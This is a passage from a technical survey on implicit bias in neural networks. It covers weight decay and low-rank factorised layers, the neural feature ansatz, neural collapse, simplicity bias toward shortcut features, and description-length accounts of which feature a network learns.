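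Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, tested the mechanism more directly. They trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with most of its weight matrices written as products UVᵀ. During training, they compared the weight decay penalty on the factors with the smallest value it could take for the same product, which is the nuclear-norm penalty on that product. The two stayed nearly equal throughout training, for several ranks and initialisations. Practical training with weight decay therefore finds a factorisation of each matrix with nearly the smallest possible penalty, as assumed in the derivation of the representation cost.

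The resulting preference for low rank may not be desirable. Khodak and colleagues proposed *Frobenius decay*, which penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the product and so removes the preference. Weight decay on the factors pulls every positive singular value down with the same force λ. Under Frobenius decay, the force on a singular value s is λs, so a value of 0.01 is pulled down with only a hundredth of the force. Frobenius decay gave better accuracy, both for compressed networks and for networks with oversized factors. With it, an oversized ResNet56 outperformed a ResNet110 that took 1.5 times as long to train and had twice as many parameters at test time.

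This is unsurprising for compressed networks, because their narrow factors already limit the rank. In the oversized networks, which are closer to the setting of linear layers, the nuclear-norm penalty did worse than the alternative. These networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output to a fixed variance, so shrinking all of a layer's singular values by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Weight decay therefore mainly affects the size of the training steps, and R_L does not describe its effect on the function.

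### First-layer weights and the AGOP

Inspecting a weight matrix is much easier than estimating an EGOP, and the neural feature ansatz connects the two. According to this ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and co-authors published in *Science* in 2024, the Gram matrix WᵀW of a layer in a trained network tracks the AGOP, with gradients taken with respect to that layer's input. For the first layer, this input is x.

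In some cases WᵀW is exactly proportional to the square root of the EGOP. Let f(x) = 4|x₁| + |x₂|, with independent inputs that are symmetric about zero. The eigenvalues of the EGOP are 16 and 1. The shallow network with the smallest weight norm uses two units for each absolute value. The inner and output weights have size 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so WᵀW has eigenvalues 8 and 2, twice the square roots of 16 and 1.

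Linear layers change the exponent. In the depth-L network that represents this function with the smallest weight norm, W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to the EGOP raised to the power 1/L. At L = 4, the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ are 2.83 and 1.41, which differ by a factor of 2, although the function's average squared slope differs by a factor of 16 between the two directions. Reading the first weight matrix would therefore understate how much more a deep network's output varies along one direction than the other.

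The main theorem on representation cost gives an inequality of the same form for every function. In a lowest-cost network, all layers have the same squared norm, which equals R_L(f). The mixed-variation bound then becomes

trace of C_f^(1/L) ≤ ‖W₁‖_F²

WᵀW and the square root of the EGOP can be far apart when a unit is rarely active. Let f(x) = [x₁]₊ + [x₂ − b]₊, with independent inputs and b so large that the second unit is active on one input in a hundred. In the shallow network that represents f with the smallest weight norm, both units have weights of size 1, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. But the eigenvalues of the EGOP are about 0.5 and 0.01. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the square root of the EGOP, each flattened into a vector, is still 0.80. The two matrices can therefore be highly correlated even when they differ greatly in the weaker direction.

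For networks with weight decay, we can derive an exact relation to set beside the ansatz. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, start from the fact that, at any point where gradient descent comes to rest, the weights equal the negative gradient of the training error divided by λ. The gradient of the output with respect to W₁, at example i, is a column δ_i times x_iᵀ, and the gradient with respect to the input is ∇f(x_i) = W₁ᵀδ_i. Multiplying the resting condition for W₁ by W₁ᵀ gives

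λW₁ᵀW₁ = −(1/n)(ℓ′₁∇f(x₁)x₁ᵀ + ··· + ℓ′_n∇f(x_n)x_nᵀ)

where ℓ′_i is the slope of the loss for example i with respect to the network's output. The AGOP multiplies each gradient by itself, while this formula multiplies it by the input and weights it by the remaining error. Nothing forces the two sums to be proportional.

At a resting point of training with weight decay, the row space of the first weight matrix equals the range of the AGOP over the training points, so the two matrices have the same rank. This is because every column on the right-hand side is a combination of the gradients ∇f(x_i), and every such gradient is a combination of the rows of W₁. The result holds for a first layer followed by any number of ReLU layers, as long as the gradients exist. It does not hold for later weight matrices, as the ReLU network for |x₁| + |x₂| showed, or for runs that stop before reaching a resting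 point.

In a convolutional network, the first weight matrix acts on small patches instead of the whole image. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image takes 27 inputs, so the matrix has rank at most 27, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs and the EGOP could have full rank. The weight ranks of image classifiers therefore provide little information about index rank. A more direct test is to project the inputs onto a few directions and check whether the predictions stay the same. Researchers have run such tests on the image datasets Imagenette and Waterbirds.

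The ansatz also led to the recursive feature machine, a kernel method that learns without a neural network. It measures the distance between two inputs x and z by (x − z)ᵀM(x − z). It starts with M equal to the identity, fits a predictor, replaces M by the AGOP of that predictor, and repeats. Suppose the target depends only on the first of 100 inputs with equal variance, and the first fit has an average squared slope of 0.5 along x₁ and 0.01 along each of the others. With the new M, x₁ accounts for 34 per cent of the average distance between inputs, up from 1 per cent, so the next fit can depend mostly on x₁. The method avoids the main weakness of a fixed kernel, and it comes to depend on few directions without linear layers or weight decay on them.

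### Pairs of matrices in attention

Transformers already contain linear layers. An attention head compares token i with token j by computing x_iᵀQKᵀx_j, where x_i and x_j are the tokens' vectors. It then applies softmax to turn these scores into weights, and uses the matrices V and O to transform the weighted average of the token vectors. There is no nonlinearity between Q and K, or between V and O, so Khodak and colleagues treat the products QKᵀ and VOᵀ as factorised layers. With token vectors of length 768 and 12 heads, for example, each factor is a 768 × 64 matrix, so each product has rank at most 64.

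Kobayashi and co-authors pointed out in 2024 that weight decay on such pairs penalises the nuclear norm of their product. This is the same penalty that applies to W in a ReLU network with one linear layer. A short calculation shows how training gets there. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to QKᵀ. Under gradient descent with very small steps and a penalty of (λ/2)(‖Q‖_F² + ‖K‖_F²),

dQ/dt = −GK − λQ, dK/dt = −GᵀQ − λK

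The terms with G cancel in the derivative of QᵀQ − KᵀK, which leaves

d(QᵀQ − KᵀK)/dt = −2λ(QᵀQ − KᵀK)

Any imbalance between the factors therefore decays like e^(−2λt), whatever the data. Once QᵀQ = KᵀK, the factors have the smallest possible penalty for their product, which is λ times the nuclear norm of QKᵀ. With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.001, the imbalance falls to 1 per cent in about 23,000 steps. Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so the terms with G no longer cancel exactly. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar method.

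A low-rank product makes a head's attention pattern depend on only a few directions of the token vectors. The network's output can still depend on many directions, because other heads can use different ones and some paths bypass the attention layer. Twelve heads of rank 64 are enough to cover all 768 directions.

The evidence on performance does not favour the nuclear norm here. Khodak and colleagues improved a translation model's performance by applying Frobenius decay to its attention products. They found the same when pre-training BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, with attention heads of both ordinary size and reduced rank. Frobenius decay also shrinks singular values above 1 more strongly than the nuclear norm does, so the improvement may not come only from the higher rank it permits.

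Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori studied weight rank in many kinds of networks, including pretrained language models. They define the stable rank of a matrix as its Frobenius norm divided by its largest singular value, so a matrix with k equal nonzero singular values has stable rank √k. Other researchers square this ratio. They proved an upper bound on the harmonic mean of the stable ranks that falls as weight decay λ increases and depends only weakly on depth. The bound is loose when λ is small. For five layers and λ = 0.01, it is about 22, but the stable rank of a 100 × 100 matrix is at most 10.

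The effect is clearer in their experiments, where average stable rank fell as λ grew, even in networks with few layers and many classification errors. They concluded that departures from the theory's assumptions changed the pattern only mildly in pretrained language models. A network that has learned little can therefore have low-rank weights, so low rank alone does not indicate good generalisation.

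Low rank may also be useful for merging networks. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained pairs of networks on separate tasks whose inputs were nearly perpendicular to each other, then added their weight matrices. The combined network performed about as well on each task as the network trained on that task, because weight decay had erased the initial weights and left matrices that barely responded to the other task's inputs. In this case the low rank comes from the inputs rather than from the directions on which the targets depend.

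### When lower output rank goes with worse generalisation

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, report a case where greater depth lowers rank and tends to reduce accuracy. They trained a ResNet-20 with a fully connected ReLU head on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. One set of runs varied the head's depth from one to eight layers, with 50 units per layer. Another varied its width from 50 to 200 units per layer, with three layers. They used no weight decay, trained for 4,000 to 5,000 epochs with very large batches, and repeated each setting five times. All the networks reached about 100 per cent training accuracy early in training.

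Garrod and colleagues measured the effective rank of the matrix of average outputs per class. They defined it as e raised to the entropy that Huh and colleagues used, so a matrix with k equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of k. The effective rank was close to 9 with one layer in the head. It fell as they added layers, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose as they widened the layers. Across 45 MNIST models, those with lower output rank generally generalised worse.

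With ten classes, *neural collapse* gives an output rank of 9. In this pattern, which often appears late in the training of classifiers, the features of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means move as far apart as possible in angle. Ten class means need nine dimensions to do this.

To explain why depth disturbs the pattern, Garrod and colleagues analysed a simplified model without ReLUs, in which p weight matrices act on features that training can set freely. Suppose each of the p + 1 matrices, counting the features as one, has Frobenius norm 1 and r equal singular values. Each singular value is then 1/√r, and the product has norm r^(−p/2), so matrices of lower rank produce larger outputs for the same sum of squared weights. The margin, the gap between the correct output and the largest wrong one, also depends on how the classes are arranged. We can compute it for ten classes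 in three arrangements: the neural-collapse pattern, five perpendicular axes with a class at each end, and ten points evenly spaced on a circle.

| Weight matrices p | Neural collapse, rank 9 | Five axes, rank 5 | Circle, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.0041 | 0.0089 | 0.0068 |
| 8 | 0.00005 | 0.00036 | 0.0017 |

Neural collapse has the largest margin at p = 1, the five axes have it at p = 2 and p = 4, and the circle has it at p = 8. Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse is not globally optimal for six or more classes at p = 2 and for four or more at p ≥ 3, though it remains a local optimum. As p goes to infinity, the circle becomes the best arrangement under some symmetry conditions on the outputs.

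The circle's larger margin comes entirely from larger outputs. If we rescale the outputs of all three arrangements to the same norm, the margins are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.03. A network with the circle makes confident predictions, but neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart, so a small disturbance can confuse them. Garrod and colleagues explain the worse generalisation this way, though their model describes only training and contains no test data.

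Their analysis of training adds a second mechanism. Close to zero, and with a special choice of initial weights, each singular value a of the output matrix grows at a rate proportional to a^(2p/(p+1)). At p = 1, the ratio between two singular values therefore stays constant at first. At p = 3, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio grows. When the larger of two singular values has grown from 0.002 to 0.1, one that started at 0.001 has reached only about 0.0065, so their ratio has increased from 2 to 15. Wide layers with random weights counteract this, because all their singular values start to grow at nearly the same rate. This would explain why wider heads have higher ranks and why neural collapse is common in practice.

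None of this contradicts the results on index rank, because Garrod and colleagues measured output rank. The two small networks at the start of this section show that either rank can be low while the other is high. Even with its ten class means arranged in a circle, the ResNet-20 can use any number of pixel directions. For single- and multi-index targets, Parkinson and colleagues study networks with one output, whose output rank cannot exceed 1 at any depth.

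The two biases nevertheless have the same mathematical basis. In both cases, the smallest sum of squared weights that gives a particular product is a Schatten quasi-norm. For one bias it applies to the matrix that multiplies the input, and for the other to the matrix of class outputs. If the target depends on only two of 20 input directions, removing the other 18 loses nothing. But ten unrelated classes need all nine output dimensions, so a penalty on rank conflicts with the task. The rank-deficient fits of Parkinson and colleagues are the corresponding failure on the input side.

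The study weakens the broader argument, which Huh and colleagues proposed for natural data, that depth improves generalisation by lowering rank. The two sets of measurements are compatible if generalisation is best at an intermediate rank. Feature rank over individual test images includes differences within a class, and lowering it removes variation that is not needed to predict the labels. But once only the nine dimensions of neural collapse remain, any further reduction has to remove distinctions between classes. Garrod and colleagues similarly observe that untrained networks can have high output rank and generalise poorly, while neural collapse generalised best among the solutions they found. They trained without weight decay, so low rank in a trained network need not come from a penalty on the weights.

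Existing generalisation bounds do not show how much low rank helps. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) proves a bound for networks with L layers of width h and rank r, trained on m examples. The bound is proportional to Lr√(h/m) times the largest singular value of each layer and a constant for each layer. With three layers of width 100 and rank 10, 50,000 examples and all other factors set to one, the bound is 1.3, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The paper also notes that no generally accepted theoretical statement explains the role of low rank in generalisation.

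A similar dependence on the task appears under a different definition of simplicity. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models, which match images with text, and called a model simpler if it responded more to coarse features than to fine detail. Replacing the ReLUs of a ResNet-50 encoder with smoother functions raised the ratio of the two sensitivities from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure based on the total variation of the outputs stayed at 0.31 to 0.32. Simpler models in this sense did better on images from a different distribution than the training data. More complex models were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that an attacker computes from the model to cause an error.

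## Which feature a network learns when several fit the data

Rank measurements describe what a trained network has learned, but they do not test whether it was predictable. A more direct test is to train a network on data in which either of two features alone determines the label, and identify its bias from the feature it uses.

### Replacing one feature at a time

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data that several features fit, using one-dimensional blocks. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a k-slab block, the classes alternate across k intervals, so separating them takes k − 1 thresholds. They call a feature simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces. One of their datasets has 50 coordinates, one linear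 and 49 with five slabs, and each coordinate determines the label on its own. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates.

One way to find out which feature a trained network uses is to replace that feature in each test example with its value from another example drawn at random. The network depends on the feature if its accuracy falls to chance, and does not use it if accuracy stays the same. Replacing the linear coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while replacing all the slab coordinates at once had no effect. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network of 2,000 units with 249 complex features. Networks trained on the same number of samples without the linear coordinate reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

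The same happened with images that each joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. However, a later reanalysis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), reports finding networks that do use the CIFAR half. Its method treats the top-ranked components of a trained network as its most important features.

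Early gradients explain part of the preference. Suppose a three-slab coordinate x₂ is 0 for one class and −1 or 1 with equal probability for the other. Then E[yx₂] = 0, so this coordinate gives no linear signal, like the link |t| in the discussion of information exponents, while the linear coordinate does. Shah and colleagues proved that when a shallow ReLU network with small initial weights is trained on data of this kind, its weights on the linear coordinate soon become larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of order √d, up to logarithms.

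The preference can reduce accuracy even on data from the training distribution. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10 per cent of the examples, so it could predict at most 95 per cent of the labels, while each seven-slab coordinate still predicted every label. Networks reached only 94 to 95 per cent test accuracy, and tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Their training accuracy was 98 per cent or more, so they had fitted most of the ambiguous training examples without learning the slabs.

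A function of a single slab coordinate needs more changes of slope than a function of the linear coordinate, and the shallow cost R₂ penalises these changes. Index rank does not explain why the networks learn the linear coordinate, because both functions vary along only one direction. Index rank is relevant to the separate finding that the networks did not combine several features, although doing so would have made them more robust.

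### Simplicity bias as dependence on a projection

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias in terms of directions. A model f of d inputs has this bias if there is a projection P, whose rank k is much smaller than d, with two properties. Writing P⊥ for the projection onto the remaining directions,

- f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x) for any two examples x and x′ from the data, and
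- a separate model trained only on P⊥x reaches high accuracy.

The first property is similar to low effective index rank. The second requires the ignored directions to contain useful information. A network that has correctly learned a single-index target therefore has low index rank but no simplicity bias in this sense.

Their main theorem assumes that the coordinates are independent once the label is known. The first coordinate x₁ is at least γ for positive examples and at most −γ for negative ones. No other coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, because each can be 0 for negative examples and either −1 or 1 for positive ones. At least one of them still determines the label through a nonlinear rule. The network is a shallow ReLU network of infinite width, trained on the whole distribution with cross-entropy loss and very small steps. Training starts in the *rich regime*,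 where the initial outputs are small enough that the inner weights must move. If γ ≥ 1 and training converges, under some technical conditions the network approaches a multiple of

f(x) = [1 + γx₁]₊ − [1 − γx₁]₊

This function has index rank 1, however many other coordinates determine the label. The result needs neither linear layers nor weight decay.

The proof starts from Chizat and Bach's theorem that such training leads to the network with the largest margin for a given sum of squared weights and biases. The margin is the smallest value of yf(x) over the data. This network is the classification counterpart of the lowest-cost shallow fit, except that the sum also includes the biases. Morwani and colleagues then choose a weighting of the hardest data points. The margin cannot exceed the weighted average of yf(x), which is also an average over the units. Only two units attain the maximum,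 √(1 + γ²)/4, and both point along x₁.

Whether a linear feature allows a larger margin than the other features depends on γ. In the hardest case, every other coordinate is exactly 0 for negative examples and −1 or 1 for positive ones. At γ = 1, the network above has a margin of 0.35, while a network that ignores x₁ can reach at most 0.10. But if γ is below about 0.2, the best network that uses only x₁ has a smaller margin than the best one that ignores it. Shah and colleagues found that networks relied exclusively on a linear coordinate even when its margin was only 0.1, a case this theorem does not cover.

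A second theorem covers the *lazy regime*, where the network starts from larger weights and behaves like a kernel method. It assumes a more specialised dataset, large d, and γ between 7 and a small multiple of √d. Under these conditions, replacing all the other coordinates never changes the predicted class. The replacement may still change the network's output, so this property is weaker than index rank 1.

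### Projection tests on image features

Morwani and colleagues tested the definition on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background usually matches the bird. They passed the images through a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which returns 2,048 features, and trained only a shallow network of 100 ReLU units on top. For P, they took the top singular directions of the shallow network's first weight matrix. They then combined Px from one example with P⊥x′ from another. The table gives results in per cent for the rich regime.

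| Data | Rank of P | Original accuracy | Mixed, label of x | Mixed, label of x′ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 49.5 | 29 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 | 34 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 25 |
| MNIST with CIFAR | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 | 39 |

On Waterbirds, three of 2,048 directions almost completely determine the accuracy. The 62.5 per cent in that row does not show that the network uses the other directions, because the classes are unequal in size, and two labels drawn at random agree that often if one class makes up three quarters of the data. The dependence on P is only approximate, since replacing the other directions changes the outputs by 25 to 39 per cent of their size (last column), although it seldom changes the predicted class.

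These directions lie in the space of ResNet-50 features, which are complicated functions of the pixels, so the test does not show that the whole classifier has low index rank as a function of the image. It also does not show what the directions encode. The three Waterbirds directions could represent the bird, the background or a mixture of both.

In the lazy regime, the first weight matrix kept a high rank throughout training. Morwani and colleagues instead searched for a projection from which the trained network could predict the labels, but from whose complement it gave uninformative predictions. They found projections of rank 1, 15, 6 and 2 for the four datasets. On ten-class Imagenette, mixing then lowered accuracy from 80.0 to 68.3 per cent, a much larger drop than in the rich regime. So a network can depend mostly on a few directions even when its weight matrix has high rank.

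### A second model on the unused directions

If the ignored directions contain useful information, a second model can learn from them. Morwani and colleagues' method, *OrthoP*, trains a first network, computes P from its first-layer weights, trains a second network on P⊥x and averages the two outputs. For the data in their theorem, the first network depends only on x₁ and the second only on the other coordinates.

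The overlap between two networks' mistakes can be measured as the share of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other network also makes. On two-class Imagenette, this share was 96 per cent for two independently trained networks and 79 per cent for a network and its OrthoP partner. On Waterbirds, it was 97 per cent for independently trained networks and 85 per cent with OrthoP. OrthoP pairs are more diverse than ordinary pairs, but their mistakes are still far from independent, probably because the features in real data are not independent given the label.

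The OrthoP pairs lost less accuracy than ordinary pairs when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the 2,048 features. A simple example shows why a second direction helps. Suppose the class shifts the features by 1 or −1 along each of two perpendicular directions, and the noise in each has standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses one direction misclassifies 16 per cent of examples, while one that adds the two misclassifies 8 per cent. Noise is a mild test, though, and these experiments do not show that OrthoP protects against a background that stops matching the bird.

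Shah and colleagues found that, on their synthetic data, ensembles of ordinary networks still ignored every complex feature, as did networks trained to resist adversarial attacks.

### How the choice changes with the amount of data

The theorems above describe a fixed preference, but the preferred feature can depend on the number of training examples N. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can first send a model, which takes C bits, and then correct its uncertainty about each label, which takes b bits per example on average. The total is C + bN. A simple feature has a small C, and a predictive feature has a small b. The complex feature becomes the better choice once N exceeds

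N* = (C_complex − C_simple) / (b_simple − b_complex)

In one task, the network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digit's shape determined the label, and its colour matched the label 75 per cent of the time. Colour alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If a model of the shape took 1,000 more bits to describe than a model of the colour, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 1,230 examples. If the colour matched 90 per cent of the time, it would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label, and the switch would come at about 2,130 examples.

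More data can also lead a network away from a reliable feature. In a second task, the shape predicted the label only 85 per cent of the time. A pattern in the last column of pixels identified which of two sources the image came from, and the source and colour together revealed the label. To use this cue, the network had to memorise 100 patterns. It relied on the shape, the stable feature, at intermediate N and on the patterns at large N, where it would therefore fail on images from a new source.

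Marty and colleagues estimated C by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative, then adding up the excess loss along the learning curve until learning was complete. A feature is therefore simple if this particular kind of network learns it from few examples. They then compared the predicted switching points with those of networks trained on all the features together, and found a correlation of 0.976 across many settings of noise and complexity.

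This is the most successful quantitative prediction among these studies, but it was tested under favourable conditions. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, and the features were known and separable. Estimating the costs also required training many networks. Real networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

The formula may explain the result that Shah and colleagues got with a noisy linear coordinate. Without that coordinate, learning a slab saves 1 bit per example, because the labels otherwise look random. With it, only the 10 per cent of examples that are ambiguous remain uncertain, so a slab saves 0.1 bits per example. If the linear model takes few bits to describe, the network needs about ten times as many examples before a slab saves more bits than its own description takes. A sample large enough to learn the slabs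 without the linear coordinate can therefore be too small to make the network switch to them when the coordinate is present. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Parity features in two architectures

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares small transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), here ordinary ReLU networks with three weight layers. Each feature is a string of random bits, and its value is the parity of an unknown half of them. Longer strings are harder to learn because there are more ways to choose half the bits: 12,870 for 16 bits and 705,432 for 22. Flipping some of the values makes a feature less predictive without changing its length.

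With a single noiseless feature and 8,000 examples, both architectures learned parities of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples, the MLP reached 22 bits, but the transformer got worse if training stayed at 10,000 steps. On 18 bits, its test accuracy fell from 76 per cent to 50 per cent, and its training accuracy fell to 51 per cent. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, the transformer reached 100 per cent. The failure therefore came from slow training, not from the larger dataset favouring a different function. With noisy labels, transformers were more robust to the noise, while MLPs did better on long strings.

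Other experiments combined several features. In one, an 8-bit feature predicted 85 per cent of the labels, and a second feature varied in length from 6 to 12 bits and in predictive power from 50 to 100 per cent. With 80,000 or more examples, both architectures used the better feature in every case, which agrees with the description-length account.

In another experiment, five short features each predicted 60 per cent of the labels and one long feature predicted all of them. A majority vote of the short features would be right 68 per cent of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly. But when the short features had 4 or 6 bits, neither architecture made proper use of a long feature of 10 bits or more. A 16-bit feature on its own had been learnable from the same number of examples. Training on fresh examples at every step helped the MLP but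 often made the transformer worse.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and only the transformer used weight decay and dropout. Paren also trained all its models with Adam or a variant of it, on artificial data with uniformly distributed inputs.

### What can be predicted, and from what

Predicting which feature a network will learn requires a list of candidate features. In the synthetic experiments, the researchers built the features into the data. On Imagenette and Waterbirds, Morwani and colleagues found the directions by inspecting the trained network. None of these studies identified the directions in natural data before training.

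The next requirement is the cost of each candidate, and with linear layers this cost depends on the depth L. Suppose a shortcut x₁ equals y/2, where the label y is 1 or −1. A second feature x₂ is 0 when y = −1, and −1 or 1 when y = 1. Three functions that fit the data are 2[x₁ + ½]₊ − 1, which uses only the shortcut, 2|x₂| − 1, which uses only the second feature, and the average of the two. Their representation costs R_L are:

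| Depth L | Shortcut only | Second feature only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 2.52 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 1.74 | 2.32 |
| 9 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 2.17 |

No other fit has a lower cost than the shortcut. At L = 2, if a unit's inner vector has length 1, its average output on the positive points differs from its output on the negative point by at most 1, and the fit needs a difference of 2. For larger L, the result follows from the main theorem of Parkinson and colleagues because the shortcut fit has index rank 1. Linear layers therefore do not change which fit has the lowest cost here. The threshold depth from earlier does not apply because both single-feature fits have the same index rank.

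Adding linear layers changes the gaps between the costs, which in this example makes it easier to predict how many directions the network uses but harder to predict which one. At L = 2, the cost of using the second feature alone is twice that of using the shortcut, but at L = 9 it is only 17 per cent higher. The cost of averaging the two features is 50 per cent higher than the shortcut's at L = 2 and 86 per cent higher at L = 9. If training ends within 20 per cent of the minimum cost at L = 9, we can therefore rule out the average, but not that the network uses only the second feature.

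A few directions can still involve many features. If x₁ and x₂ both equal y, the minimum-norm fit uses both, because it varies along (1, 1), the direction in which the two classes are furthest apart. A network can combine features into one direction like this when a threshold on their sum separates the classes. The bias leads a network to ignore a feature that needs its own direction, such as |x₂|.

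The optimiser can also weaken the bias, as Muon does, or strengthen it. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, conclude that sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss, favours solutions that share features across examples more strongly than SGD does. Sample size matters too, because it appears in the description-length formula and because gradient descent needs enough examples to find a direction at all.

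This information lets one bound the number of directions for a network close to the lowest-cost fit, and often predict which of a few known candidates the network will use. Once the directions are known, behaviour on new data is the easiest part to predict. Changing an input perpendicular to them should rarely alter the predicted class, but a small change along them can reverse it. Shah and colleagues computed perturbations that each degraded a network's predictions across the data, and more than 99 per cent of each perturbation fell on the simplest feature.

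### When "simple" does not mean few directions

Parities of every length are single-index models, so index rank, which counts the directions a function depends on, does not distinguish a 6-bit parity from a 12-bit one, although networks learn the shorter one much more easily. At very large L, the representation costs of both approach 1, so representation cost no longer captures this difference either.

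*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks use either a few low-frequency components of an image or many high-frequency ones, but never a few high-frequency ones. Each component corresponds to one or two fixed directions in pixel space, so a few high-frequency components would involve no more directions than a few low-frequency ones. A preference for few directions therefore cannot explain why networks use a few components only when they are low-frequency.

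*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a network's output bends along straight lines between data points. It fits polynomials to the output along these lines and averages their degrees, weighted by the coefficients. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this measure tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than sharpness did, while the norm of the weights correlated negatively with the gap. The measure can rank functions in the opposite order to index rank. For example, x₁² + ··· + x₂₀² varies in all 20 directions but has degree 2 along every line, whereas cos(50x₁) varies in only one direction but needs a high-degree polynomial.

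Paren argues that the different definitions of simplicity all measure the information needed to describe a function, and are likely to agree closely except in carefully constructed examples. That may often be true, but predicting which directions a network will learn requires evidence about the directions themselves.

### Why the same bias helps and harms

Weight decay and gradient descent respond to the training data and to the weight norm needed to fit them. Neither depends on whether a feature will still predict the label on other data. If the target depends on a few directions and the fit with the smallest weight norm uses the same ones, the network ignores the other directions and doesn't fit noise in them. It then needs fewer samples and is insensitive to changes in the irrelevant inputs.

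If a spurious feature is the simplest, the network learns it by the same process. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training images but only half of the images after deployment. A network that uses only the background falls from 95 to 50 per cent accuracy, although its index rank is still low. Whether the bias helps therefore depends on whether the simplest predictive feature is also stable, meaning that it remains predictive after deployment. In the second task of Marty and colleagues, the simpler feature was the stable one, and too much data led the network away from it.

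Held-out data from the training distribution often cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Tuning the number of linear layers on such data, as Parkinson and colleagues recommend, guards against rank-deficient fits but not against shortcuts. Detecting a shortcut requires examples in which the candidate features predict different labels, such as a photo of a water bird on land.
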